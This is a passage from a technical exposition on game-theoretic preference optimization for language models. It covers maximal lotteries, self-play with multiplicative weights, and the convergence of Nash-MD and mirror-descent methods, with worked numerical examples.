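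The versions are not all the same rule. Kreweras used only the direction of each majority. In the running example, this gives each response a probability of 1/3, and A beats that mixture 56.7% of the time in the preference game. Fishburn allowed a family of rules, including one that uses the margins and therefore matches the preference game. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker note in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* that people often overlook these differences.

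Brandl and colleagues show that two requirements single out the version with plain margins. Population-consistency requires that if two groups of voters would each choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. The Nash policy meets this requirement because its win rate among the combined raters is a weighted average of two win rates that are both at least one half. Composition-consistency requires that adding variants of an option, which all voters rank next to each other, does not change the probabilities of the other options. The variants must also divide their share as they would if they were the only options. If raters prefer C to a variant of it 55% of the time, C keeps the full 4/9 and the variant gets nothing.

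No rule that selects a set of winners without assigning probabilities can satisfy both requirements. Borda's rule is population-consistent but sensitive to copies. H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that any rule of this kind that always elects the Condorcet winner violates population-consistency. Maximal lotteries satisfy both and always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one. Under mild technical conditions, such as continuity, they are the only rule that satisfies both.

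The original proof described an electorate by the share of voters holding each ranking. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) extend the proof to finite numbers of voters and show that it needs an infinite supply of possible alternatives. If only four or five alternatives are possible, other rules satisfy the same requirements, although every lottery they select is still approximately maximal.

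*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) makes the connection to language models explicit, arguing that Nash learning from human feedback and its variants inherit the democratic properties of maximal lotteries. The match is exact only without a KL penalty. With the penalty, a response's probability also depends on its probability under the reference policy. The other responses keep their shares if C and its copy split the reference probability that C had alone, but they lose some if the copy brings extra reference probability. The axioms are therefore a good argument for the unpenalized game, but a weaker one for the policies most trainers aim for.

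### From search results to language models

Researchers in reinforcement learning first extended the duels from single choices to sequences of actions. In *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Ellen Novoseller and colleagues, including Yue, had the learner run two policies and observe which run a person preferred. They still assumed that a hidden reward explained the choice. In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023), Yuanhao Wang, Qinghua Liu and Chi Jin also considered preferences without such a reward. They took the von Neumann winner as the goal and reduced the search for it to solving a two-player game. In late 2023, Munos and colleagues released their version for language models, in which the action is the response to a prompt. Swamy and colleagues followed in early 2024.

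Three ideas from dueling bandits carry over to language models: feedback by comparison, the minimax solution and no-regret learning. Many of the language-model methods use updates based on mirror descent, which is a no-regret algorithm.

Language model training did not adopt the bandit algorithms themselves, mainly because there are too many possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the Interleaved Filter would have to try each one at least once. Dudík and colleagues' faster algorithms can handle huge classes of policies, but the number of comparisons they need still grows with the square of the number of actions, which here is the number of possible responses.

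Language model training also had to abandon separate estimates for each pair. In the Interleaved Filter, comparing A with B does not improve the estimate for A and C. A neural preference model generalizes from the pairs it was trained on to new ones, which makes the problem manageable, but its predictions lack the confidence intervals that the bandit proofs require.

Regret also has a different role in language model training. Employees had to use the search engine during the experiments, whereas a language model's users usually interact only with the finished policy. A bad response during training uses some computing time and a judgment. Regret is still useful in proofs because low average regret implies low exploitability, as in the sparring argument.

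Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, observe that most analyses of Nash methods overlook exploration. These analyses treat the preference probabilities as known and address only how fast an algorithm reaches the equilibrium, but in practice the policy determines which comparisons the trainer sees. Nan and colleagues construct a case in which a standard iterative method stays a constant distance from equilibrium, with high probability, until it has drawn on the order of $e^{1/(4\tau)}$ samples, because the reference policy almost never gives an important response. This expression is about 12 at $\tau = 0.1$ but about 70 billion at $\tau = 0.01$. They propose sampling some responses from an opponent that targets poorly explored parts of the game.

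## Self-play with a single learner

The sparring method of Dudík and colleagues trains two learners against each other. For language models, this requires keeping two networks in memory and preventing either from overpowering the other. Swamy and colleagues proved that the second learner is unnecessary because, in a preference game, a model that trains against its own responses gets just as close to equilibrium. The guarantee applies to the average of the policies produced during training, not to the final policy.

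### No-regret learning and equilibrium

The proof builds on a classical result. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, studied a learner who plays a game for $T$ rounds against an opponent who may do anything. After each round, the learner finds out how well each of its $n$ options would have done. In the preference game the options are responses. If the learner plays $\pi_t$ and the opponent plays $q_t$ in round $t$, the learner's regret is

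$$\mathrm{Reg}(T) = \max_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y \succ q_t) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\pi_t \succ q_t).$$

This is the number of additional wins, in expectation, that the best single response would have brought in hindsight. Freund and Schapire's algorithm keeps a weight for each option, multiplies it after every round by a factor that is larger the better the option did, and plays each option with a probability proportional to its weight. With a suitable factor,

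$$\frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T} \le \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{T}} + \frac{\ln n}{T}$$

whatever the opponent does, so the regret per round goes to zero.

Freund and Schapire then pit this learner against an opponent that always plays the best reply to the learner's current mixture. They show that the average of the learner's mixtures approaches equilibrium as fast as the regret per round shrinks. With a language model, finding the best reply would take a full training run in every round. Using a second no-regret learner as the opponent takes less compute, and the average still approaches equilibrium, by the earlier sparring argument.

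### Why one copy is enough

Suppose two copies of the same algorithm start from the same policy $\pi_1$. The first copy's payoff for a response $y$ is $P(y \succ \pi_1)$. The second copy's payoff is $1 - P(\pi_1 \succ y)$, which is the same number by antisymmetry. The copies therefore make identical updates and arrive at the same $\pi_2$, and the same reasoning applies to every later round. If the algorithm uses random numbers, the copies have to share them. Since the two copies never differ, the trainer can leave out the second and train the first against itself.

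With $q_t = \pi_t$, the second sum in the regret is simply $T/2$, because a policy wins half the time against itself. Let $\bar\pi$ be the average policy, which gives each response its average probability under $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$. Then

$$\mathrm{Expl}(\bar\pi) = \max_y P(y \succ \bar\pi) - \tfrac12 = \max_y \frac1T \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac12 = \frac{\mathrm{Reg}(T)}{T}.$$

The first step holds because some best opponent always gives the same response. The second holds because the win rate against a mixture is the average of the win rates against its parts. So the exploitability of the average policy equals the learner's regret per round. Swamy and colleagues call $\bar\pi$ a $2\,\mathrm{Reg}(T)/T$-approximate minimax winner, where the factor of 2 appears because they add what both players could gain by switching. The result holds for any no-regret algorithm.

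Self-play with a single learner depends on antisymmetry. If a judge picks the first of two identical responses 60% of the time, the two roles have different payoffs and the copies of the learner diverge. Averaging the judge's verdicts over both orders of the responses restores antisymmetry.

The proof also assumes that the learner sees the win rate of every response. Swamy and colleagues extend it to a learner who sees only one comparison per round, between two samples from its own policy. The learner divides each outcome by the probability of the sampled response to correct for how rarely it tries some responses. It also occasionally picks a response at random. For a fixed, finite set of responses, the exploitability of the average still shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

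### The multiplicative-weights update on the running example

With a single prompt-and-response exchange, Freund and Schapire's algorithm in self-play becomes the multiplicative-weights update, also called Hedge:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t \mid x)\big).$$

Responses with a higher win rate against the current policy gain probability relative to the others, and the step size $\eta$ sets how fast. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) derives a regression loss for language models from this formula.

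In the running example with $\eta = 1$ and a uniform start, A has a win rate of 0.567, while B and C each have 0.467. The update multiplies A's probability by $e^{0.567} \approx 1.76$ and the other two by $e^{0.467} \approx 1.59$. After normalization, the policy is about (0.356, 0.322, 0.322). The table shows later updates.

| Round | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C |
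|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.567 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| 2 | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.564 | 0.454 | 0.475 |
| 5 | 0.424 | 0.270 | 0.306 | 0.547 | 0.422 | 0.504 |
| 10 | 0.487 | 0.172 | 0.340 | 0.501 | 0.407 | 0.546 |
| 26 | 0.220 | 0.156 | 0.625 | 0.437 | 0.600 | 0.497 |
| 39 | 0.249 | 0.425 | 0.326 | 0.605 | 0.498 | 0.422 |
| 42 | 0.341 | 0.397 | 0.261 | 0.607 | 0.442 | 0.449 |
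| 51 | 0.582 | 0.134 | 0.284 | 0.497 | 0.352 | 0.576 |

A starts at its equilibrium share of one third, but it grows because B, which it beats easily, is too common and C is too rare. As A replaces B, C wins more often because it beats A 70% of the time, and by round 5 it wins more than half of its comparisons. A's share peaks in round 10 and C's in round 26. By then, B is doing well because C is so common. B's share peaks in round 39, followed by A's again. In round 42, the policy has too much B and too little C, as at the start, but it is farther from the equilibrium.

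One can show that it moves outward in every round. Take the logarithm of the update and average it over the Nash policy $\pi^*$, which in this example ties with every opponent:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{t+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t) + \log \sum_y \pi_t(y)\, e^{\eta \left(P(y \succ \pi_t) - \frac12\right)}.$$

The exponents average to zero under $\pi_t$, since a policy ties with itself. Because the exponential function is convex, the sum is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if all the responses do equally well. The divergence from the Nash policy therefore grows every round, since the policy never reaches the equilibrium exactly from this start. Between rounds 1 and 42, the divergence rises from 0.038 to 0.099. A smaller step size slows the drift but doesn't reverse it. At $\eta = 0.1$, one loop takes roughly 400 rounds.

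In the limit of infinitely small steps, the drift disappears but the cycling remains. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, proved that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point, infinitely often. This holds for a family of learning rules, so replacing the KL divergence with another penalty on step size doesn't help. With steps of ordinary size, multiplicative weights ends up near the boundary, where some options have almost no probability, even if the equilibrium mixes all of them. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) calls this earlier result discouraging. According to *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021), learners who update on sampled play also concentrate around deterministic strategies. Neural networks can circle too, as a simulated robot did in one of Swamy and colleagues'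 control experiments.

Trainers can easily miss the cycling if they compare each policy only with the previous one. Each update shifts probability toward responses that beat the current policy, so the new policy always beats its predecessor (or ties, if nothing changes). Yet in the example, the round 26 policy beats the round 10 policy 51.4% of the time, the round 39 policy beats the round 26 policy 52.6% of the time, and the round 10 policy beats the round 39 policy 52.4% of the time.

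### The average policy and the last policy

The average policy over the same run is close to equilibrium. Over the first 41 rounds, about one loop, the average probabilities of A, B and C are 0.322, 0.229 and 0.449, compared with 0.333, 0.222 and 0.444 at equilibrium. The best opponent wins 50.6% of the time against the average policy but 61% against the policy at round 41.

Theorists call the first result average-iterate convergence. In last-iterate convergence, the policies themselves approach equilibrium. Language model developers need last-iterate convergence because they normally deploy a single network. *GARIP* (2026) makes the same point about self-play with deep networks in general.

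Deploying the average would mean storing every checkpoint and picking one at random for each response. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, object to the storage and inference compute this requires. The chosen checkpoint also has to write the entire response, because switching partway through can produce answers that no checkpoint would give. Suppose one checkpoint always answers "Yes, certainly" and another always answers "No, never". If the system picked between them with equal probability for each word, and each checkpoint kept to its own word in each position, a quarter of the answers would be "Yes, never".

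Averaging the networks' weights takes little compute but yields a different policy from averaging their response probabilities. For example, suppose a model's only parameters are the unnormalized log-probabilities of three responses, A, B and C. One checkpoint gives A 89.99% of the time, B 0.01% and C 10%, and another has the figures for A and B swapped. The average policy gives C 10% of the time. Averaging the parameters instead produces a model that gives C 84% of the time, because averaging logarithms favors a response with moderate probability under both checkpoints over one with almost no probability under either one of them. In a deep network, the relationship between weights and probabilities is far more complicated. A trainer could teach a new model to imitate samples from the average policy, but that requires another training run and only approximates the average.

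In practice, trainers keep one checkpoint. The theoretical version of Swamy and colleagues' algorithm returns the mixture of all policies, while the practical version returns the policy that does best on validation data. Wu and colleagues' convergence theorem also covers only the mixture. Its proof adapts one from Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). Neither method's guarantee applies to the checkpoint that trainers keep. A short run may cover only part of a loop, in which case the response the model favors depends on when training stops. In the example, it would be A in round 10, C in round 26 and B in round 39.

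Even for the mixture, the guarantee is weak at the scale of language models. Freund and Schapire's bound depends on the number of responses only through its logarithm, which is about 1,080 for $10^{470}$ possible responses. But starting from a uniform policy, it would still take around 900,000 rounds to bring the bound on exploitability down to 0.05. The bound is pessimistic, since for three responses and 41 rounds it is 0.26, while the average policy in the example had an exploitability of 0.006. The guarantee also requires a fixed preference model. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) shows that if payoffs vary periodically, the average can fail to converge even when the equilibrium stays the same. This is a concern for trainers who update the preference model during the run.

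Other algorithms can make the last policy converge, and Swamy and colleagues suggest optimistic mirror descent. Convergence of the last policy is harder to achieve when players see only sampled outcomes. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reports that in this setting the average policy can approach equilibrium at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, but the last policy can do so at best at $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation and $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability. Halving the error takes 4 times as many rounds at the first rate, 8 times at the second and 16 times at the third. The same paper presents an algorithm whose last policy achieves $t^{-1/2}$ if each player also sees what the opponent played. Trainers who use self-play always have this information, but the error also depends on the number of options, which the rate again omits.

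### When one response beats all the others

The cycling needs a cycle in the preferences. Swamy and colleagues show that self-play is much faster when there is a clear winner. Suppose a response $y^*$ beats each of the others with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \delta$, and that no other response beats another by more than this margin. Then $y^*$ does at least as well as any other response $y$ against every opponent, and better by at least $\delta$ against $y^*$ itself. Its lead in win rate over $y$ is therefore at least $\delta\,\pi_t(y^*)$. Since $y^*$ gains on every rival in every round, its probability never falls below its starting value $\pi_1(y^*)$, and from a uniform start

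$$\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_{t+1}(y^*)} \le \exp\!\big(-\eta\, \delta\, \pi_1(y^*)\, t\big).$$

The probabilities of the losing responses shrink exponentially, so total regret soon almost stops growing. Swamy and colleagues bound the exploitability of the average policy by a term of order $n \log T / (\delta T)$ for $n$ options, compared with the usual $1/\sqrt{T}$. The last policy does better than the average, which still includes the poor policies from early in the run. *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) notes the same drawback of averaging in standard game benchmarks.

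For a language model, the speed depends on $\pi_1(y^*)$, the probability that the starting model gives the best response, which is tiny for any particular long text. A unique winner is also unlikely when many responses differ only by a comma. Swamy and colleagues' full version of the theorem therefore allows a set of winners, provided that the margins among them are less than half the margins by which they beat all other responses.

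The limit on the other responses' margins excludes some harmless cases. In the earlier example, where X beats Y and Z 55% of the time and Y beats Z 95% of the time, the margin between Y and Z far exceeds the limit. From a uniform start, the policy first shifts toward Y because Y beats Z so often. Once Z's share falls below one ninth, X starts to gain on Y, and the policy eventually settles on X.

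## Mirror descent to the equilibrium of the KL-regularized game

When preferences are cyclic, multiplicative weights in self-play circles the equilibrium, and only the average policy approaches it. Munos and colleagues add KL regularization to the game so that the last policy converges too. The regularized game has a different equilibrium, and some opponents can beat its equilibrium policy more than half the time.

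### A charge for leaving the reference policy

In the regularized game, a policy $\pi$ that plays against $\pi'$ receives

$$P_\tau(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu) + \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \mu).$$

Each player loses $\tau$ times its divergence from the reference policy $\mu$, and the other player gains the same amount. The two payoffs still sum to one and the game is symmetric, so its value is still one half. But a payoff is no longer a probability and can be negative.

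Trainers add the KL penalty for the same reasons as in ordinary RLHF, but it also guarantees that the game has exactly one equilibrium. Without the penalty, adding an exact copy of C to the running example would give the game infinitely many Nash policies, because a policy could split the 4/9 probability between C and its copy in any way.

To find it, fix the opponent $\pi'$. The opponent's charge doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the player maximizes $P(\pi \succ \pi') - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \mu)$. This is the RLHF objective with the win rate against $\pi'$ as the reward, and its solution is proportional to $\mu(y)\exp(P(y \succ \pi')/\tau)$. At equilibrium, the policy is the best reply to itself:

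$$\pi^*(y) \propto \mu(y)\, \exp\!\big(P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau\big).$$

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) calls this a quantal response equilibrium, a term from economics for an equilibrium in which players choose better options more often but don't always choose the best one. Since $\pi^*$ appears on both sides, the equation has to be solved numerically.

It has only one solution. Suppose $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ both satisfy it. Take the logarithm of both equations, subtract one from the other, and then subtract the average of the result under $\pi_2$ from its average under $\pi_1$. The normalizing constants cancel, which leaves

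$$\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1 \| \pi_2) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_2 \| \pi_1)\big] = P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_1) + P(\pi_2 \succ \pi_2) - P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - P(\pi_2 \succ \pi_1).$$

The right-hand side is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 - 1 = 0$ by antisymmetry. Both divergences must then be zero, so the two policies are the same. Munos and colleagues use the same cancellation in a more general proof that also covers equilibria where the two players differ.

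### The lost guarantee

The table shows the equilibrium of the running example when $\mu$ is uniform over the three responses. The last column gives the highest win rate any opponent can achieve against the equilibrium policy in the original game, which has no KL penalty.

| $\tau$ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.374 | 0.301 | 0.324 | 55.6% (A) |
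| 0.1 | 0.392 | 0.225 | 0.383 | 51.3% (A) |
| 0.01 | 0.341 | 0.219 | 0.440 | 50.2% (C) |
| Original game | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 50% |

At $\tau = 0.5$ the equilibrium is hardly less exploitable than the reference policy, which A beats 56.7% of the time. It is an equilibrium only because of the KL penalty. An opponent who always answers A has a divergence of $\log 3$ from the reference, so the penalty is about 0.55, which leaves a payoff of about 0.01.

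A weaker guarantee survives. Because $\pi^*$ is the best reply to itself, every opponent $\pi'$ satisfies

$$P(\pi' \succ \pi^*) \le \tfrac12 + \tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \| \mu) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \mu)\big].$$

No policy that stays as close to the reference $\mu$ as $\pi^*$ does can beat $\pi^*$ more than half the time. Trainers who distrust the preference model far from $\mu$ may not want a much stronger guarantee.

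### Why not jump to the best reply?

We can try to solve the fixed-point equation by inserting the current policy on the right-hand side, taking the result as the next policy, and repeating. In the running example this works at $\tau = 0.5$. From a uniform start, the shares of A, B and C are (0.379, 0.310, 0.310) after one round and (0.379, 0.298, 0.323) after two, which is within 0.005 of the equilibrium.

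At $\tau = 0.1$ this method fails. The policy gives C 64% of the time after three rounds, B 74% after four and A 94% after five. Each policy is a strong reply to the previous one, and when the KL penalty is small, a strong reply is nearly pure, so the policy moves around the cycle in large jumps. A usable algorithm has to take smaller steps.

### Nash-MD

Nash-MD, short for Nash mirror descent, is Munos and colleagues' algorithm for the regularized game. Each round has three steps:

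1. Form a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, $\pi_t^\mu(y) \propto \pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\, \mu(y)^{\eta\tau}$.
2. Compute the win rate $P(y \succ \pi_t^\mu)$ of every response against this mixture.
3. Set $\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^\mu(y)\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t^\mu)\big)$.

The last step is the multiplicative-weights update, with the mixture replacing the current policy both as the starting point and as the opponent.

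As an example, take $\tau = 0.5$, $\eta = 0.5$ and a current policy of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The reference policy has a weight of $\eta\tau = 0.25$ in the mixture, which is (0.533, 0.234, 0.234). Against the mixture, A wins 54.7% of the time, B 35.7% and C 53.6%. The exponential step then gives a new policy of (0.545, 0.217, 0.238), which reduces the divergence from the equilibrium, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi)$, from 0.104 to 0.059.

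### Why the last policy converges

Munos and colleagues prove that in every round

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{t+1}) \le (1 - \eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t) + 2\eta^2.$$

The proof treats the mixing and the exponential step separately. Mixing in the reference policy gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t^\mu) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t) + \eta\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \mu) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t^\mu \| \mu)\big].$$

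For the exponential step, taking logarithms and averaging under $\pi^*$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{t+1}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t^\mu) + \eta\big[\tfrac12 - P(\pi^* \succ \pi_t^\mu)\big] + \log \sum_y \pi_t^\mu(y)\, e^{\eta\left(P(y \succ \pi_t^\mu) - \frac12\right)}.$$

The final logarithm is the outward push that makes unregularized self-play spiral away from the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues bound it by $2\eta^2$.

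Adding the two results combines the bracketed terms into $\eta\big[\tfrac12 - P_\tau(\pi^* \succ \pi_t^\mu)\big]$. This can't be positive, because $\pi^*$ scores at least one half against any opponent in the regularized game. Dropping it leaves the recursion. The terms combine this way because the mixture $\pi_t^\mu$ is both the opponent in the win rates and the policy whose KL penalty appears in the first inequality.

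In the recursion, a term proportional to $\eta$ pulls the policy toward the equilibrium, and a term proportional to $\eta^2$ pushes it away. With a constant step size, the bound can't fall below $2\eta/\tau$, where the two terms balance. This limit comes partly from the algorithm itself, because a policy that Nash-MD leaves unchanged is the best reply to its own mixture with $\mu$, which differs slightly from the policy. In the running example with $\tau = \eta = 0.5$, Nash-MD settles at (0.376, 0.303, 0.321), while the equilibrium is (0.374, 0.301, 0.324). In Zhou and colleagues' simulations with a constant step size, Nash-MD converged quickly at first but also leveled off short of the equilibrium.

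The step size therefore has to shrink. Munos and colleagues use $\eta_t = 2/(\tau(t+2))$, counting rounds from zero. In the first round $\eta\tau = 1$, so the mixture is simply $\mu$, the old policy drops out, and the divergence is at most $2/\tau^2$. In later rounds, if the divergence is at most $8/(\tau^2(t+1))$ before the update, then afterwards it is at most

$$\frac{t}{t+2} \cdot \frac{8}{\tau^2(t+1)} + \frac{8}{\tau^2(t+2)^2} \le \frac{8}{\tau^2(t+2)}.$$

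By induction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_T) \le 8/(\tau^2(T+1))$ after $T$ rounds. The bound applies to the last policy.

It is also very loose. By Hoeffding's lemma, a standard result on bounded random variables, the outward push is at most $\eta^2/8$, which makes the whole bound 16 times smaller. Even the smaller bound can be uninformative. In the running example at $\tau = 0.5$, the uniform policy is 0.004 from the equilibrium, but the published bound guarantees a policy that close only after about 7,800 rounds.

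### Playing against the current policy

Ordinary online mirror descent, applied to the regularized game, follows the slope of the payoff at the current policy. The update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t^\mu(y)\, \exp\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_t)\big).$$

It starts from the same mixture as Nash-MD, but the opponent is $\pi_t$ itself. Sampling from $\pi_t$ is easier because it is the model being trained, whereas sampling from the mixture requires combining two models.

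Munos and colleagues, who introduced Nash-MD, argued that this difference mattered. The standard regret analysis of online mirror descent covers only the average policy, and they did not expect the last policy of self-play to converge. They do cite Shani and colleagues (2024), who proved that the last policy converges under this same update. The convergence rate in that proof depends on the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response it can produce, which is extremely small for long texts. The Nash-MD bound doesn't contain this probability.

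Later work removes most of this advantage. In 2026 Nan and colleagues proved that online mirror descent with a constant step size satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_{t+1}) \le (1-\eta\tau)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi_t) \qquad \text{if} \qquad \eta \le \frac{\tau}{\tau^2 + 1/4}.$$

The bound has no additive term, so the divergence shrinks geometrically to zero. It also doesn't depend on the smallest reference probability. The difficulty in the proof is that the win rates are computed against the old policy while the update moves to a new one. This causes an error that grows with the distance between the two policies. Each mirror-descent step also contributes a negative term proportional to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{t+1} \| \pi_t)$, which outweighs the error when the steps are small enough.

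The simulations by Zhou and colleagues fit this result. They describe earlier theory as showing only that online mirror descent converges on average, at a rate of $1/T$. But in their experiments with exact win rates, its last policy did about as well as that of their own geometrically convergent method, except when the KL penalty was small.

Close to the equilibrium in the running example, the unregularized update with $\eta = 1$ increases the distance to the equilibrium by about 1.3% per round. With regularization $\tau = 0.1$ and the same step size, online mirror descent reduces the distance by about 8.5% per round. Nan and colleagues' condition would only allow steps up to 0.38 here, so it is sufficient but not necessary for convergence.

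### Preferences that are nearly additive

The limit on the step size is set for the worst possible preferences. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, show that larger steps are safe when the win rates are close to differences of scores. They mainly propose a different method, in which a model repeatedly samples a new response that tends to improve on the last one, but they also analyze the regularized game.

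Let $s$ be the smallest number for which some scores $f$ satisfy

$$\big|P(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 - \big(f(y) - f(y')\big)\big| \le s$$

for every pair of responses. If $s = 0$, the preferences are additive, and the equilibrium is exactly the RLHF solution with $f$ as the reward. Koriyama and Liang work with $s/\tau$, which measures the departure from additivity relative to the charge. They bound it using triples of responses. Add up the margins over one half around a triple, counting losses as negative, and take the largest absolute total over all triples. Then $s$ lies between one third of this total and the total itself.

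With only three responses, $s$ is exactly one third of the sum of the margins around the cycle. The margins in the running example are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, so $s = 0.3$. The best scores put A 0.1 above B and C, and each response then beats the next one in the cycle by 0.3 more than the difference between their scores.

Preferences can fit a Bradley-Terry model exactly, and so have no cycles, without being additive. A reward model perfectly fits the earlier example with odds of 9 to 1, 4 to 1 and 36 to 1, but $s$ is about 0.08 because the logistic function flattens out when odds are lopsided. When score differences are small, the logistic function is almost a straight line, so Bradley-Terry preferences are very nearly additive.

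The algorithm that Koriyama and Liang analyze uses a different opponent. Each round first computes the best reply to the current policy in the regularized game, then takes a mirror-descent step against that reply. In the notation used here, the divergence from equilibrium again shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\tau$ per round, now for any

$$\eta \le \frac{\tau}{\tau^2 + s^2}.$$

This is Nan and colleagues' limit with the actual departure from additivity, $s$, in place of its worst-case value of one half. The table shows how many rounds are needed under each guarantee to bring $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \| \pi)$ to 0.01. The counts for the two geometric rates are for the largest permitted step and a start at $\mu$, where the divergence is at most $1/(2\tau)$ because $\pi^*$ earns at least one half against $\mu$.

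| Guarantee | $\tau = 0.5$ | $\tau = 0.1$ | $\tau = 0.008$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues | 3,200 | 80,000 | 12.5 million |
| Online mirror descent, Nan and colleagues | 7 | about 160 | about 34,000 |
| Koriyama and Liang, with $s = 0.3$ | 4 | about 60 | about 12,000 |

The last column uses the value of $\tau$ that Munos and colleagues selected for their summarization experiments. All three guarantees worsen roughly as $1/\tau^2$, so even the geometric rates guarantee only slow convergence when $\tau$ is small.

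Koriyama and Liang also show that repeatedly jumping to the best reply converges to the equilibrium if $s < \tau$. Each jump then multiplies the total variation distance to the equilibrium (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) by at most $s/\tau$. The running example meets this condition at $\tau = 0.5$, where $s/\tau = 0.6$, but not at $\tau = 0.1$, where $s/\tau = 3$ and the policy cycled.

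The first jump, starting from $\mu$, is ordinary RLHF with each response's win rate against the reference policy as its reward. Koriyama and Liang prove that if $s/\tau$ is small, the second jump adds nearly all of the effect of non-additive preferences. In the running example at $\tau = 0.5$, the first jump gives B and C equal shares because their average win rates are equal, and the second raises C above B. The best opponent wins 56.2% of the time against the RLHF policy and 55.6% against the equilibrium, so solving for the equilibrium improves little on RLHF here. The improvement is larger when $\tau$ is small compared with $s$, but these algorithms also need many rounds in that case.

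Because $s$ is a maximum over all the responses that the reference policy can produce, a single strongly cyclic triple makes it large even if the language model almost never writes any of the three. Koriyama and Liang acknowledge that setting their step size requires knowing $s$ and that computing it exactly may be hard.

### From a table to a language model

All these convergence proofs assume that the learner stores a separate probability for every response and knows every win rate exactly. With a language model, however, a trainer estimates win rates from a few sampled responses.

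Zhou and colleagues quantify the effect of noise on their method, which takes a trial step, measures win rates against the resulting policy, and repeats the step from the original policy using those win rates. If the noise in each win rate has variance $\sigma^2$, the method converges as fast as it would without noise, but only down to an error of about $4\sigma^2 \log(3n)/\tau$ for $n$ possible responses. With $10^{470}$ responses and $\tau = 0.1$, an error of 0.01 would require averaging about a million comparisons for every response in every round. The theorem also limits the step size to about $1/(2n)$. These requirements make the guarantee useless for text, though Zhou and colleagues do train language models with the method at ordinary step sizes.

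Another problem for Nash-MD is that the geometric mixture's normalizing constant is a sum over all possible responses, which is infeasible to compute. Munos and colleagues instead mix the two models' probabilities one token at a time. This produces a different policy, and they don't determine how different it is. Their language-model version also replaces the full exponential step with a single policy-gradient step.

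Finally, a network can't adjust the probability of one response without affecting others. Tiapkin and colleagues study self-play by policy gradient when the policy depends on shared parameters. Their proof that the last policy converges requires $\tau$ to exceed a threshold, which depends on how strongly the parameters influence the probabilities. They don't know whether training is actually unstable below the threshold or whether a better proof could remove it. But in their simulations with neural networks, the exploitability of Nash-MD and all the other baselines rose and fell during training. They add a second KL penalty for moving away from a recent version of the policy, which removes the threshold from the theorem.

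## Reaching the equilibrium of the original game

The KL penalty makes the last policy converge, but to a policy that some opponents beat more than half the time. A smaller τ reduces this disadvantage, but the number of rounds needed grows roughly as $1/\tau^2$. Two families of methods try to make the last policy a Nash policy of the original game, which has no KL penalty. One repeatedly solves the regularized game and moves the reference policy each time, and the other looks one step ahead before each update.

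Both make the same repair to multiplicative weights. The plain update raises the responses that beat the policy being left behind. Suppose it raised the responses that beat the policy it arrives at:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y) \propto \pi_t(y)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, P(y \succ \pi_{t+1})\big).$$

This is a proximal point step. In the running example with $\eta = 1$, the plain update moves a policy near the equilibrium about 1.3% farther from it each round, while the proximal step moves it about 1.3% closer. The proximal step is difficult to compute because $\pi_{t+1}$ appears on both sides of the equation.

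### Moving the reference policy

The proximal step is the equilibrium equation of the regularized game, with $\pi_t$ as the reference policy and $\tau = 1/\eta$. Any method that solves the regularized game can therefore carry it out:

1. Solve the regularized game with the current reference policy, for example by mirror descent.
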